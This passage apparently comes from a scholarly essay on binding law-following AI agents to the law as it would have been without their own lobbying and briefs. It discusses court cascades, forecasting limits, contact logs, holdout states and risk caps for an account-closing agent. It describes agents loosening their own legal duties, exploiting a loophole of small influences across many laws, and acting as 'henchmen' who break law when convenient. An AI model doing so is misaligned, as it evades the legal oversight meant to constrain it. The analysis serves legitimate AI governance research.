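Judges may also follow a ruling that doesn't bind them because they think the other court knew something they don't. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models appeals courts trying to work out how a supreme court would interpret the law. Each court has some information of its own and sees what earlier appeals courts decided. Later courts rely more on those decisions and less on their own information, and they can all repeat the same mistake.

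A simplified version shows how much the first ruling can matter. Suppose the state's highest court would read "routine" narrowly, and that each court studying the statute alone has a 0.7 chance of reaching that reading. Courts see earlier rulings but not the reasons, give each informative ruling the same weight as their own view, and follow their own view if the evidence is balanced. If the first two rulings agree, they outweigh the third court's view, so it copies them, and so does every court after it. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next court starts afresh. From a fresh start, the probability that courts settle on the wrong reading is

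0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.16.

If the first court rules narrowly, the probability of a lasting error falls to 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.05. If the agent's brief leads that court to rule broadly instead, and later courts take the ruling as the first court's own view, the probability rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.16, or about 0.41. The brief has then made a lasting error about eight times as likely. Once courts start copying earlier rulings, their own rulings add no new information. If the agent took twenty unanimous broad rulings as strong evidence of how courts would have ruled without its brief, it could be counting its own influence twenty times.

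Eric Talley doubts that this happens often. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), he objects that the conditions for a cascade are highly restrictive, in part because judges can pass on information in written opinions. A court that reads why the first judge chose the broad reading can judge the argument for itself. The objection is weaker if judges lack time to read closely, as the Wikipedia trial in the Irish High Court suggests, or if the opinion omits what persuaded the judge. *The Path Dependence of the Law* suggests that precedent also discourages judges from noticing changed conditions, because they needn't justify a decision as long as they see nothing new in the case.

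Daughety and Reinganum illustrate their model with a provision that six federal appeals courts had upheld before the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional. The example shows that many courts can agree on a view that the Supreme Court later rejects, but not that they copied one another, since six courts could reach the same view independently. Their warning that a shared mistake may go uncorrected is easier to accept, because the Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which lower courts agree. Even if it does review one, it may treat the agreement as a reason to uphold the mistake. Bruhl describes *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011), in which the Court gave "strong consideration" to the fact that all but one of the appeals courts had ruled the same way.

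### Which disputes reach a judge

A precedent also affects which cases courts get to hear. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, represent each dispute as a point on a line, with the legal standard at another point. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and loses every case on the other. Both parties know where the standard is, but each makes an independent error in judging where their own case lies. They go to trial if

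P₁ − P₂ > (C − S)/J,

where P₁ and P₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, C is their combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. Suppose a trial costs $2,000 more than settling and the dispute is over $10,000. The customer's estimate then has to exceed the firm's by more than 20 percentage points.

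*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains why such gaps are more likely in close cases. If the customer thinks her case is exactly on the standard, she gives herself a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the firm places the case one standard deviation lower, it gives her a 16 per cent chance, and the 34-point gap leads to a trial. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower, she puts her chance at 2.2 per cent and the firm puts it at 0.1 per cent, so they settle.

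A broad ruling that changes the standard also changes which cases are contested. Customers with arguably routine closures now expect to lose, so they settle or give up, and the disputes that reach court concern closures at the edge of the broad reading. Judges then have few occasions to reconsider whether the standard should have changed.

There is direct evidence that settlement is selective. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files. Of the claims involving a real error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the others. In thirteenth-century England, judges began taking jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries convicted 37 per cent of the defendants who had settled and 82 per cent of those who hadn't. But a study of New York cases in which lawyers worked for a share of the winnings found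 little or no selection.

Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win close to half of all trials, whatever the law is, if the parties predict accurately and have equal stakes. If that were true, the agent could learn nothing about the broad ruling's effect from how often customers win. Klerman and Lee disagree, because Priest and Klein inferred a settlement rate of 99 per cent from a trial rate of 1 per cent, but judges dispose of many cases without a trial. A better estimate of the settlement rate in the United States is about two-thirds. Selection is therefore only partial, and the agent can still learn something about the law from win rates.

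In the sign-off case, the firm also has more to lose from a bad precedent than one customer has to gain from a good one, because it will close many more accounts. It can settle the claims it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win. Priest and Klein's model then predicts that customers will win less than half of the trials, though the evidence for this is weak. One study that Klerman and Lee review found a win rate only 3.8 points lower when the defendant had more at stake. Settling a claim is ordinary business, which counterfactual binding leaves in place. But an agent that recommends a settlement to keep a court from narrowing the exemption is helping to make law, and should count that advice as part of its influence.

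### Whether the law corrects itself

An early influence eventually stops mattering if later courts would have reached the same rule anyway. Scholars of law and economics, including Richard Posner, have long argued that the common law tends towards efficient rules. In one version of the argument, inefficient rules cause more costly disputes, so people challenge them more often and courts get more chances to replace them.

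Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, test the logic with a model about dog bites. A judge chooses how aggressive a dog must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, before its owner is liable for not using a leash. Some judges favour owners, some favour victims and some are unbiased. A later judge can replace the threshold, but doing so costs her effort, k. She therefore overrules only if

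(existing threshold − her preferred threshold)² ≥ 2k.

The same scale could run from 0 for plainly routine closures to 1 for highly unusual ones, with closures below the threshold exempt. If k is 0.02, a judge overrules only when the threshold is at least 0.2 away from the one she prefers.

| Thresholds that the three groups of judges prefer | Who overrules whom | What happens to the first ruling |
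|---|---|---|
| 0.42, 0.50, 0.58 | Nobody overrules anybody | It stands forever |
| 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | The outer groups overrule each other | It stands if it was 0.50; otherwise the law switches between 0.35 and 0.65 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | Every group overrules the others | The law keeps switching among all three |

In the first row, a brief that moved the threshold from 0.50 to 0.58 has a permanent effect because no later judge dislikes the new threshold enough to change it. In the second row, a brief that moved the first ruling from 0.50 to 0.65 would replace a permanent rule with one that never settles. In the third row, the next judge imposes her own threshold regardless of the one she inherits, so the effect is gone after one decision.

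Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that overruling rarely leads to efficient law. Challenges to bad rules don't solve the problem, because litigants who know the judges' leanings will also challenge a good rule if they expect a sympathetic court. Their model assumes that judges have fixed preferences and care more about the rule than about who wins the case. These assumptions fit research finding that the US Supreme Court tends to overrule precedents that conflict with its political orientation. But judges probably don't divide along political lines over account closures, so the first row may be the best guide to the sign-off case.

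In *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer are more optimistic about *distinguishing*, in which a court keeps a precedent but limits it to certain facts. They find that distinguishing doesn't guarantee efficient rules but improves the law on average, because it responds to the circumstances of each case. For example, a court could accept the broad reading for accounts with no money in them and require sign-off for the rest. In *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, Zywicki attributes the common law's efficiency partly to weak precedent and competition between courts, and he thinks later changes in these institutions caused that efficiency to decline.

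Even if the common law improves itself over time, it might not return to what it would have been without the AI's influence. The actual line of cases and the imagined one could each improve and still end at different rules.

Legislatures can correct courts more directly. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to complain of unequal pay, and in January 2009 Congress changed the law so that similar claims could proceed. But a chamber that passed the exemption by 31 votes to 29 may not find a majority to narrow it. If it later re-enacts the exemption without comment, courts may infer that it has accepted the broad reading. Judges are also slow to stop citing a precedent that a legislature has overridden. Brian Broughman and Deborah Widiss found in 2017 that citations fall far less after a legislative override than after a court overrules its own precedent.

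### What remains after ten decisions

These theories disagree about whether an early influence fades, lasts or grows, and a simple model shows how much that matters. Let the *displacement* be the distance between the enacted law and the uninfluenced law, and suppose that each later decision multiplies it by r. If the first displacement is d₀, the displacement after n decisions is

dₙ = d₀rⁿ.

Suppose the chamber would have passed the exemption anyway (candidate law A). Without the agent's brief, the court would have treated a closure as routine if the customer had not used the account for 12 months, and for simplicity, assume the threshold would have stayed there. With the brief, the court accepts 9 months, so the displacement is 3 months.

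| r | Share of displacement left after ten decisions | Months of disuse the enacted law then requires | Account unused for 11 months | Account unused for 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 11.7 | Both laws require sign-off | Both laws require sign-off |
| 1 | 100% | 9 | Only the uninfluenced law requires it | Both laws require sign-off |
| 1.1 | 259% | 4.2 | Only the uninfluenced law requires it | Only the uninfluenced law requires it |

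Counterfactual binding matters only for closures that fall between the two laws. At r = 0.8, the gap between them nearly disappears, so the enacted law becomes a good estimate of the uninfluenced one. At r = 1.1, the gap grows to include accounts that were not in dispute when the agent wrote its brief.

Gennaioli and Shleifer's first row corresponds to r = 1. Distinguishing and overruling can push r below 1, while increasing returns and the spread of a precedent by analogy could push it above 1. No study cited here measures r, and small differences in it matter. After ten decisions, 35 per cent of the displacement remains if r is 0.9, about three times as much as if r is 0.8. An agent that keeps filing briefs also adds new displacement. If each brief moved the law by half a month and r were 0.8, the total displacement would approach 0.5/(1 − 0.8), or 2.5 months, even though each brief's effect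 fades.

The multiplication works only while r stays roughly constant. An r of 1.1 can't last, because the required period would be negative by the fifteenth decision. A ruling from the state's highest court may end the displacement at once. A legislature angered by the broad reading might repeal the exemption, which could leave the law stricter than it would have been without the agent. Some questions have only two possible answers, so the displacement can't shrink by degrees. In a cascade, courts settle on either the broad reading or the narrow one.

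### Errors in forecasting a chain of rulings

The displacement is a fact about the law. How well the agent can predict the uninfluenced line of cases is a separate matter. Suppose five rulings each depend on the one before, and the agent predicts each correctly with probability 0.7, given that its earlier predictions were correct. It gets the whole chain right with probability

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

If each ruling is predicted with 90 per cent accuracy and errors are independent, the chance of predicting five rulings in a row correctly is 59 per cent. At 82 per cent, the best recent accuracy for predicting who wins in the US Supreme Court, the chance is 37 per cent, and the legal rule a court will adopt is harder to predict than the winner.

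A large forecasting error doesn't imply a large displacement. If r is 0.8, the agent may be unable to work out how courts would have ruled without its influence, but after enough decisions it hardly needs to, because little of the displacement remains. If r is 1 and judges follow precedent mechanically, the agent can confidently predict every later ruling from the first, but the whole displacement remains.

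Multiplying the probabilities can also make the forecast look worse than it is. If the agent's mistakes all have one cause, such as a wrong idea of how judges interpret statutes, it may get all five rulings right or all five wrong. The chance of predicting all five correctly could then be as high as 0.7. If the fifth court considers the question afresh, the agent needs to predict only that court's ruling.

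The agent may also need only the final reading, not every step. Suppose each court either keeps the previous reading of "routine" or switches to the other one, and the agent misjudges each choice independently with probability 0.3. Two mistakes cancel out, so its prediction of the last reading is correct whenever it makes an even number of them. The probability of that is

(1 + 0.4⁵)/2 ≈ 0.505,

three times the chance of getting the whole chain right, but hardly better than tossing a coin. With a 0.1 chance of error at each step, it would be 0.66.

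Suppose the agent predicts that, without its brief, the fifth ruling would read the exemption broadly. The last estimates for the chamber were 0.66 for candidate law A and 0.17 for C (no bill). At 0.7 accuracy per ruling, the probability that the uninfluenced law permits the closure is 0.17 + 0.66 × 0.505, or 0.50. At 0.9, it is 0.61. Raising the accuracy per ruling from 70 to 90 per cent therefore adds only 11 percentage points, partly because the rulings matter only under A.

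## How much an agent would have to forecast, and how to reduce it

The sign-off example has so far involved one statute, one disputed word and one state. But an agent that closes accounts across the country for ten years will have testified and filed briefs many times, and any of these may have affected later law.

### Counting the questions

Before closing any account, the agent has to work out which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. If the customer and the firm are in different states, the agent may need the uninfluenced law of both. It also has to decide which areas of law matter. The sign-off statute clearly does, but a discrimination statute or contract law might too.

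For each rule, the agent then needs to know:

- what the legislature would have enacted
- how courts would have interpreted it
- how far the agent's own contributions explain any difference from the enacted law
- what later statutes and rulings would have followed

Three rules in two states give 24 questions about one closure.

The amount an agent would have to forecast grows fastest for later law. Suppose the agent makes two contributions a year in each state, and each state's courts and legislature together make three decisions a year about account closures. Each contribution could affect every later decision in its state, so after T years each state has about 2 × 3 × T²/2, or 3T², possible links between contributions and decisions. If states copy one another, a contribution in one state could also affect decisions in all the others.

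| Years since deployment | One state | 40 states that never copy | 40 states that copy one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 120 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 75 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 12,000 | 480,000 |

Most contributions probably change nothing, and for one closure only the final law of one or two states matters, so the agent doesn't need a separate forecast for each link. But it has to examine the links before it can tell which ones to ignore.

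The chance that at least one link matters also rises with time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. If an event has probability f each year and the years are independent, its probability over T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

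If the agent had a 5 per cent chance each year of changing a state's rule on closures, the chance that it had done so at least once would be 40 per cent after ten years and 72 per cent after 25. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up.

Forecasting also gets harder when several agents lobby the same chamber, because counterfactual binding removes only the agent's own contributions. If ten firms' agents lobbied, each would have to estimate a different law, the one that would exist if it had not lobbied, and predict how the other nine would have responded to its silence. A regulator checking all ten would need ten estimates for the same kind of closure.

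### How well people and AI systems forecast

*Superforecasters* are the people with the best records in forecasting contests. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

There is much less evidence about longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues chose to study national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons because these change slowly, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Even so, specialists beat generalists only on nuclear weapons. Policy changes are closer to what the agent has to predict, and in Tetlock's earlier research on forecasts of up to five years, experts had trouble predicting them more accurately than simple extrapolation from past rates.

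AI systems have caught up quickly on short-range questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of AI systems scored about 20 points per question worse than a team of professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points by summer 2026, too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time. One of the questions was about lawmaking, namely whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

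The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for people and machines having answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgment. One system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, and this partly answers Good Judgment's objection.

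The leading system on that test searches for recent information before it answers. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models without search on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), while forecasting the base rate for every question scored about 0.216. On the few dozen questions about politics, the models' scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.219. Even the small overall advantage may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because one model's training data ran to January 2026, when some of the answers were already public.

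The agent can search for anything that happened before its testimony, but there are no records of the session that would have followed without that testimony. The news it does find may not improve its forecast. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that news improved models' forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

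All these tests score predictions of things that happened, usually within months. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) scores predictions of what would have happened, using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers saved a game, changed one thing, such as a country's form of government, and let the altered version run. Because nobody can rerun history, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, also used simulations to test counterfactual forecasting.

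On average, all nine models in the main comparison predicted the altered game slightly better when they knew about the change. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when the question specified the new government. Answering 50 per cent to everything would have scored 0.25. In ordinary games, the nine models' average score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is also worse than always answering 50 per cent. These models date from 2025, and the game's computer-run players follow fixed rules, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a current model would predict a legislature. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute also found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and that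 experts there expect gradual improvement.

An agent could therefore predict next month's vote as well as the best human forecasters and still be poor at estimating how the law would have developed over ten years without the AI's influence.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to check answers to questions that will never resolve. Each forecaster is rewarded for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of good forecasters. In a randomised test on questions that did have answers, this method produced forecasts as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. A developer could ask two panels whether the exemption would have passed without the testimony and compare the agent's estimate with theirs. Forecasters have a reason to ignore evidence that the other panel lacks, so both panels would need to see the agent's records. Panels of AI systems built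 on the same model might also agree because they share a mistake.

### Dropping laws that don't govern the agent

The agent could reduce the number of laws it has to forecast instead of improving its forecasts. Counterfactual binding is meant to stop an agent from loosening its own duties, so the agent can ignore laws that impose no duties on it. For example, if it helped draft a bill on school meals, it doesn't need to estimate what that bill would have been without its help.

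In the sign-off case, the agent would no longer have to estimate whether the broad reading of "routine" spread to insurance claims, unless it handles such claims. It could also ignore states that copied the exemption if it closes no accounts there. It would still have to estimate what the chamber and the court would have done. The amount of forecasting therefore falls a lot for an assistant that advises on many subjects, but only a little for an agent that only manages accounts.

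A firm could exploit the limit through a law that gives customers less time to sue. Such a law imposes no duty on the agent, but it makes a wrongful closure cheaper for the firm. The developer could extend the rule to laws on penalties, deadlines and proof that help enforce the agent's duties, though each added law would increase the amount to estimate.

### Keeping a record of contacts

Some of the earlier estimates depended heavily on which members had heard the testimony. A log could establish whom the agent contacted directly if it stored the time, recipient and full text of every contact with lawmakers, their staff and the courts, along with anything the agent wrote for a person to present. Someone other than the firm should hold the log, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

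The most useful finding is often that the agent had no contact with a state. If the agent works in 40 states and the log shows contacts in only six, the other 34 need no estimate, provided they didn't copy the six and nobody else passed on the agent's arguments. In the example where states never copy each other, this reduces the number of possible links after ten years from 12,000 to 1,800.

For the sign-off bill, the log would replace guesses about which members the agent approached. The agent could also compare dates to check whether a trade group had proposed the exemption before the testimony. But the log can't show whether a member who heard the argument found it convincing or repeated it to a colleague.

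If everything is recorded, a legislator's aide might stop asking the agent useful questions, and the drafts of a brief could reveal the firm's legal strategy to the customer's lawyers. Sealing the log until the agent wants to rely on a law it influenced would reduce both problems.

### Barring the agent from arguing about its own duties

A developer could also forbid the agent to lobby or litigate over rules that bind it. If the agent had written no testimony and no brief, the enacted law would count as uninfluenced, in the narrow sense used for the sign-off bill. The agent would not need to estimate probabilities for A, B and C or predict how the court would have read "routine". The firm could still send a human lobbyist and use any exemption she won, so this ban is milder than forbidding the agent to benefit from laws it helped to make.

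Legislators would lose some information. An agent that handles thousands of closures may know better than anyone how often a day's delay lets a fraudster empty an account. The developer could let it answer factual questions from the legislature, on the record and without recommendations. But facts can also persuade, as the experiments with the legislative staffer suggest.

The bar also has to cover the agent's work that people present as their own. Otherwise the firm's lobbyist can ask the agent for a speech and read it out. Even an agent that tries to comply can't always tell which laws will later govern it. It might write a brief in an ordinary contract dispute in 2026, and a court might apply the resulting ruling to account closures in 2029. And a bar that starts today doesn't undo the influence of testimony the chamber has already heard.

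### Keeping the agent out of some jurisdictions

Synthetic control is less reliable because firms send their agents to legislatures where they expect to win. To avoid this problem, a developer could randomly choose some states before deployment and keep the agent from testifying or filing briefs there. Those states' laws would develop without the agent's direct influence, so the developer could observe later law there instead of forecasting it. This would help most with long chains of rulings, which are the hardest to predict.

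There are too few states for a precise comparison. Suppose the developer holds out 10 of 40 states, and five years later 6 of those 10 require sign-off for routine closures, compared with 12 of the other 30. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 35 points. Splitting the states evenly would only reduce the margin to about 30. If held-out states copy the others, the difference will also understate the agent's influence.

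Randomizing individual bills instead of whole states gives more data. If about half of the bills pass, 200 bills in each group give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and roughly 770 in each reduce it to 5. The developer could also randomly assign the brief in each lawsuit to the agent or to human lawyers. But these comparisons lose the main advantage of holding out whole states, because a bill the agent leaves alone is still before a chamber that the agent has influenced in other ways.

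With enough cases, the agent could measure its own average effect. It would no longer need to estimate its persuasiveness from experiments on human lobbyists, or to simulate a court's response to a different brief. It would still have to judge whether its testimony decided a particular vote, such as one of 31 to 29.

A firm that holds out states gives up the agent's help there, and it will be most tempted to break the rule when an important bill comes up. The developer therefore has to enforce the restriction itself.

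### Voting again after disclosure

The state that passed the sign-off bill can no longer serve as a holdout, but its chamber could vote again. The firm would first publish the agent's log, so members would learn which arguments came from an AI working for a firm with an interest in the exemption. The chamber would then decide whether to keep the exemption.

The exemption could pass this second vote even if the influence remained. In the earlier example with five undecided members, the testimony raised each one's chance of voting yes from 0.4 to 0.6. If these five now decide afresh, the exemption passes with probability 0.32 if disclosure completely undoes the persuasion and 0.68 if it has no effect. An agent that initially considered these two cases equally likely should therefore lower its probability that disclosure worked from 50 to about 32 per cent after seeing the exemption pass again.

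Influence on the agenda can have a lasting effect even if nobody was persuaded. In the chamber with three blocs, the testimony changed only the order of votes. A later vote on whether to keep the exemption or switch to the strict bill would still favour the exemption by 40 to 20, so disclosure would not change the result.

Disclosure can also push the law too far from what the AI favored. Rosário thought it would have defeated the water meter bill that ChatGPT wrote. Members who reject an exemption because an AI argued for it might have accepted it from a human lobbyist.

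Researchers could test this by randomly assigning legislators to three groups. The first would never hear the argument, the second would hear it without learning its source, and the third would hear it and learn the source later. If support in the third group fell to the level of the first, disclosure would have removed the influence on average. If it fell below that level, disclosure would have overcorrected.

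The better argument for a second vote is that it gives the exemption new authority. Law was chosen as the constraint on AI agents partly because elected legislatures make it. If a chamber knows what the agent did and still wants the exemption, a developer could reasonably let the new vote replace the uninfluenced law. The agent would no longer need probabilities for A, B and C. If the chamber rejected the exemption, it could itself choose between the strict bill and no bill. If it defined "routine" clearly, the agent would have little left to predict about the court. But the agent could then gain by shaping its own rules, as long as its arguments still persuaded the chamber after disclosure, so it should at least stay out of the second debate.

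Legislatures have little time for sign-off votes. If a hundred firms' agents each influenced one law a year, the chamber would need a hundred extra votes a year, and members would probably approve the laws in batches without reading the logs. The chamber might also never return to the sign-off bill. Until it does, the agent has to use whatever estimate it has to decide whether to close the account.

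## Decision rules for an agent that does not know the uninfluenced law

The agent still has to either close the customer's account at once or get a human to sign off first. *Law-Following AI* accepts that a law-following agent should sometimes take an action that may be illegal. It leaves open how much legal risk is acceptable, but suggests that some risk is probably acceptable for at least some laws, because it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts and because legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

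Only the first reason, the difficulty of prediction, applies to counterfactual binding. Breaking an enacted statute can prompt a court to reconsider it, but no court will reconsider a statute that no legislature passed. The uninfluenced law is even harder to predict, so an agent that accepted no risk at all could do very little.

### Costs for the sign-off bill

Suppose closing the account at once causes a loss of 5 if B is the uninfluenced law and no loss otherwise. Getting sign-off always causes a loss of 1, from the employee's time and the delay. The probabilities come from the earlier vote forecast. For simplicity, assume for now that without the agent's brief, the court would have read the exemption broadly, so A permits the closure.

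| | A: bill with the exemption | B: bill without it | C: no bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Cost of closing at once | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of getting sign-off | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 5 measures how bad it is to break the uninfluenced law, not what the firm might have to pay. No court would fine the firm for breaking a hypothetical statute, so a figure based on likely penalties would be zero. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only so that he can predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. An agent that counted only penalties would resemble him even under enacted law, and *Law-Following AI* compares its AI henchmen to him. The developer should choose the number for a violation, because the firm would have a strong incentive to set it near zero.

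### Lowest expected cost

The expected cost of an action a is

EC(a) = Σₛ p(s) × c(a, s),

where p(s) is the probability of candidate law s and c(a, s) is what the action costs if s is the uninfluenced law. Closing the account has an expected cost of 0.17 × 5, or 0.85, and sign-off costs 1. An agent that minimises expected cost closes the account.

More generally, if sign-off carries a loss of k and a violation a loss of v, closing has the lower expected loss when the probability of a violation is below k/v, here 20 per cent. The estimate of 17 per cent is only slightly below that threshold. If each of the four doubtful supporters had a 0.12 rather than 0.1 probability of voting no without the testimony, B would have a probability of 0.20 and the two options would have the same expected loss. The assumption about the court matters even more. If the court had only an even chance of reading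 the exemption broadly, the probability of a violation would be 0.50 and the expected loss from closing would be 2.5.

A deeper problem is that this rule treats breaking the law as a loss that other losses can outweigh. Suppose the agent is certain of B, but sign-off would carry a loss of 10 because the only employee who can give it is on a long flight. Closing carries a loss of 5, so the agent would close and knowingly break the uninfluenced law, as a henchman would.

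Making the cost of a violation infinite doesn't help. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of violating the law would then have the same infinite expected cost as a certain violation. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calls this difficulty "Pascalian paralysis". (Deontologists hold that some kinds of act, such as lying, can be wrong even when they have the best consequences, and their theories face the same question about risk that law-following agents do.)

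The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a compromise in which ordinary benefits count only up to a ceiling, and a violation counts for more than that ceiling. In its example, saving lives never counts for more than 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent. If the agent never counted the harm from seeking a sign-off as more than 1, and still counted the harm of a violation as 5, it would never knowingly break the uninfluenced law or run a risk above 20 per cent of breaking it. But it would treat a delay that lets a fraudster empty a hundred accounts as no worse than one that wastes an employee's morning.

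Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a version of the expected-cost rule as the default. The agent rates the strength of the reasons for each option under each theory (the option's "choiceworthiness"), averages those ratings weighted by the theories' probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. Critics object that different theories may have no common scale. Candidate laws raise the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how much worse it is to break a privacy law than to skip a sign-off.

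An agent can avoid comparing how bad different mistakes would be by following the most likely theory and ignoring the rest. For the sign-off bill, that means following A. But the result depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. If it listed four versions of the exemption separately, each with a probability of 0.165, B and C would become the most likely laws, even though nothing about the chamber had changed.

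### Caps on the probability of violation

A developer could instead cap the probability that an action violates the uninfluenced law. A 5 per cent cap forbids the closure, but a 20 per cent cap allows it. If sign-off counts as 1 and a violation counts as 20, the expected-cost rule gives the same answers as a 5 per cent cap. Unlike that rule's threshold, though, the cap does not change when the firm has more to gain.

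One objection is that any particular number is arbitrary. Seventeenth-century Catholic theologians disagreed about where to set the threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists told people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

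Tarsney derives a limit of 50 per cent from the principle that an agent should not choose a stochastically dominated option, which is hard to reject. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. In his example, a man has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Tarsney assumes that keeping a binding promise is better than any ordinary benefit and that breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. Helping the friend then dominates going to the game exactly when the probability that he promised is at least 50 per cent.

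The same reasoning applies to the account. Under the less favourable estimate, the uninfluenced law has a 0.50 probability of requiring sign-off. The table lists the four possible outcomes from worst to best.

| Outcome | Chance of doing at least this well with sign-off | Chance of doing at least this well by closing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a sign-off that the law required | 1 | 1 |
| Getting an unnecessary sign-off | 1 | 0.5 |
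| Closing lawfully without sign-off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Getting a sign-off that the law required | 0.5 | 0 |

Sign-off does at least as well as closing in every row and better in two, so the agent should choose it. If the probability of a duty were 0.17, closing would do better in the third row, by 0.83 to 0.17, and neither option would dominate.

Tarsney presents this as a minimum standard and allows stricter ones. Stricter standards are needed because in simple cases the limit is 50 per cent for every kind of duty. A judge who thought a defendant had a 49 per cent chance of being innocent could not dismiss the risk just because it was below half. A developer could set a lower cap for laws that protect people from serious harm, but the dominance argument would not help in choosing that cap.

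### Many small risks

A cap on the risk of acting wrongly can look strict for one act but be loose when applied separately to many. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, show this with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier. He may shoot a deliberate killer but not someone who hasn't noticed the danger. Suppose the cap on the chance of shooting an innocent skier is 5 per cent, and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The cap permits either shot on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so the cap forbids shooting both.

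Tarsney replies that an agent should judge each choice separately, even if it carries out two choices with one bullet. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, Tarsney treats this as a single choice with a combined risk, and he admits that the result is hard to accept. For account closures, the agent's permission to close a batch would depend on whether the software lets it deselect individual accounts.

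Over many independent acts, even a small risk per act makes at least one violation nearly certain. In Tarsney's example of a thousand acts with a 1 per cent risk each, the chance is about 99.996 per cent.

However, closures under a single statute are not independent. If B is the uninfluenced law, every closure without sign-off violates it, and otherwise none does. After a thousand closures, the chance of at least one violation is still 17 per cent, but the expected number of violations is 170. A cap on the chance of any violation would therefore allow a thousand closures whenever it allowed one.

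When the risks from different statutes are independent, capping each one separately leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent testified on 20 bills, each time with a 5 per cent chance of loosening the law. A 5 per cent cap lets it rely on all 20 laws, although on average one of them is looser only because of the agent. The agent could keep the benefits of its influence by exerting a little of it on each of many laws.

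A developer could close this loophole with a budget for total risk. Tarsney finds such a budget implausible for people, because one person could have to avoid a risk that another may take, merely because she has used more of her lifetime allowance. An agent with a budget might likewise close one customer's account without sign-off in March and send an identical case to a human in November. But a budget seems easier to defend as a company's operating rule than as a moral principle, since the developer is responsible for the total.

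The budget should limit the expected number of violations, not the chance of ever committing one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any large criminal justice system will almost certainly convict some innocent people, so no such system could meet a low limit on the chance of ever convicting one. If the agent closes 10,000 accounts a year, a budget of 50 expected violations a year allows an average risk of 0.5 per cent per closure, and the agent could accept more risk in urgent cases by accepting less elsewhere.

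Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggested in 2008 that the cap should apply separately to each person whose rights are at stake. Each customer would then know the greatest risk she faced. But the philosopher Michael Huemer objected that such a rule allows risks just under the cap to be imposed on many people, yet forbids a risk just over it for one person. With a 5 per cent cap, the agent could impose a 4.9 per cent risk on each of 1,000 customers, with 49 violations expected, but could not impose a 5.1 per cent risk on one.

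### The most pessimistic plausible theory

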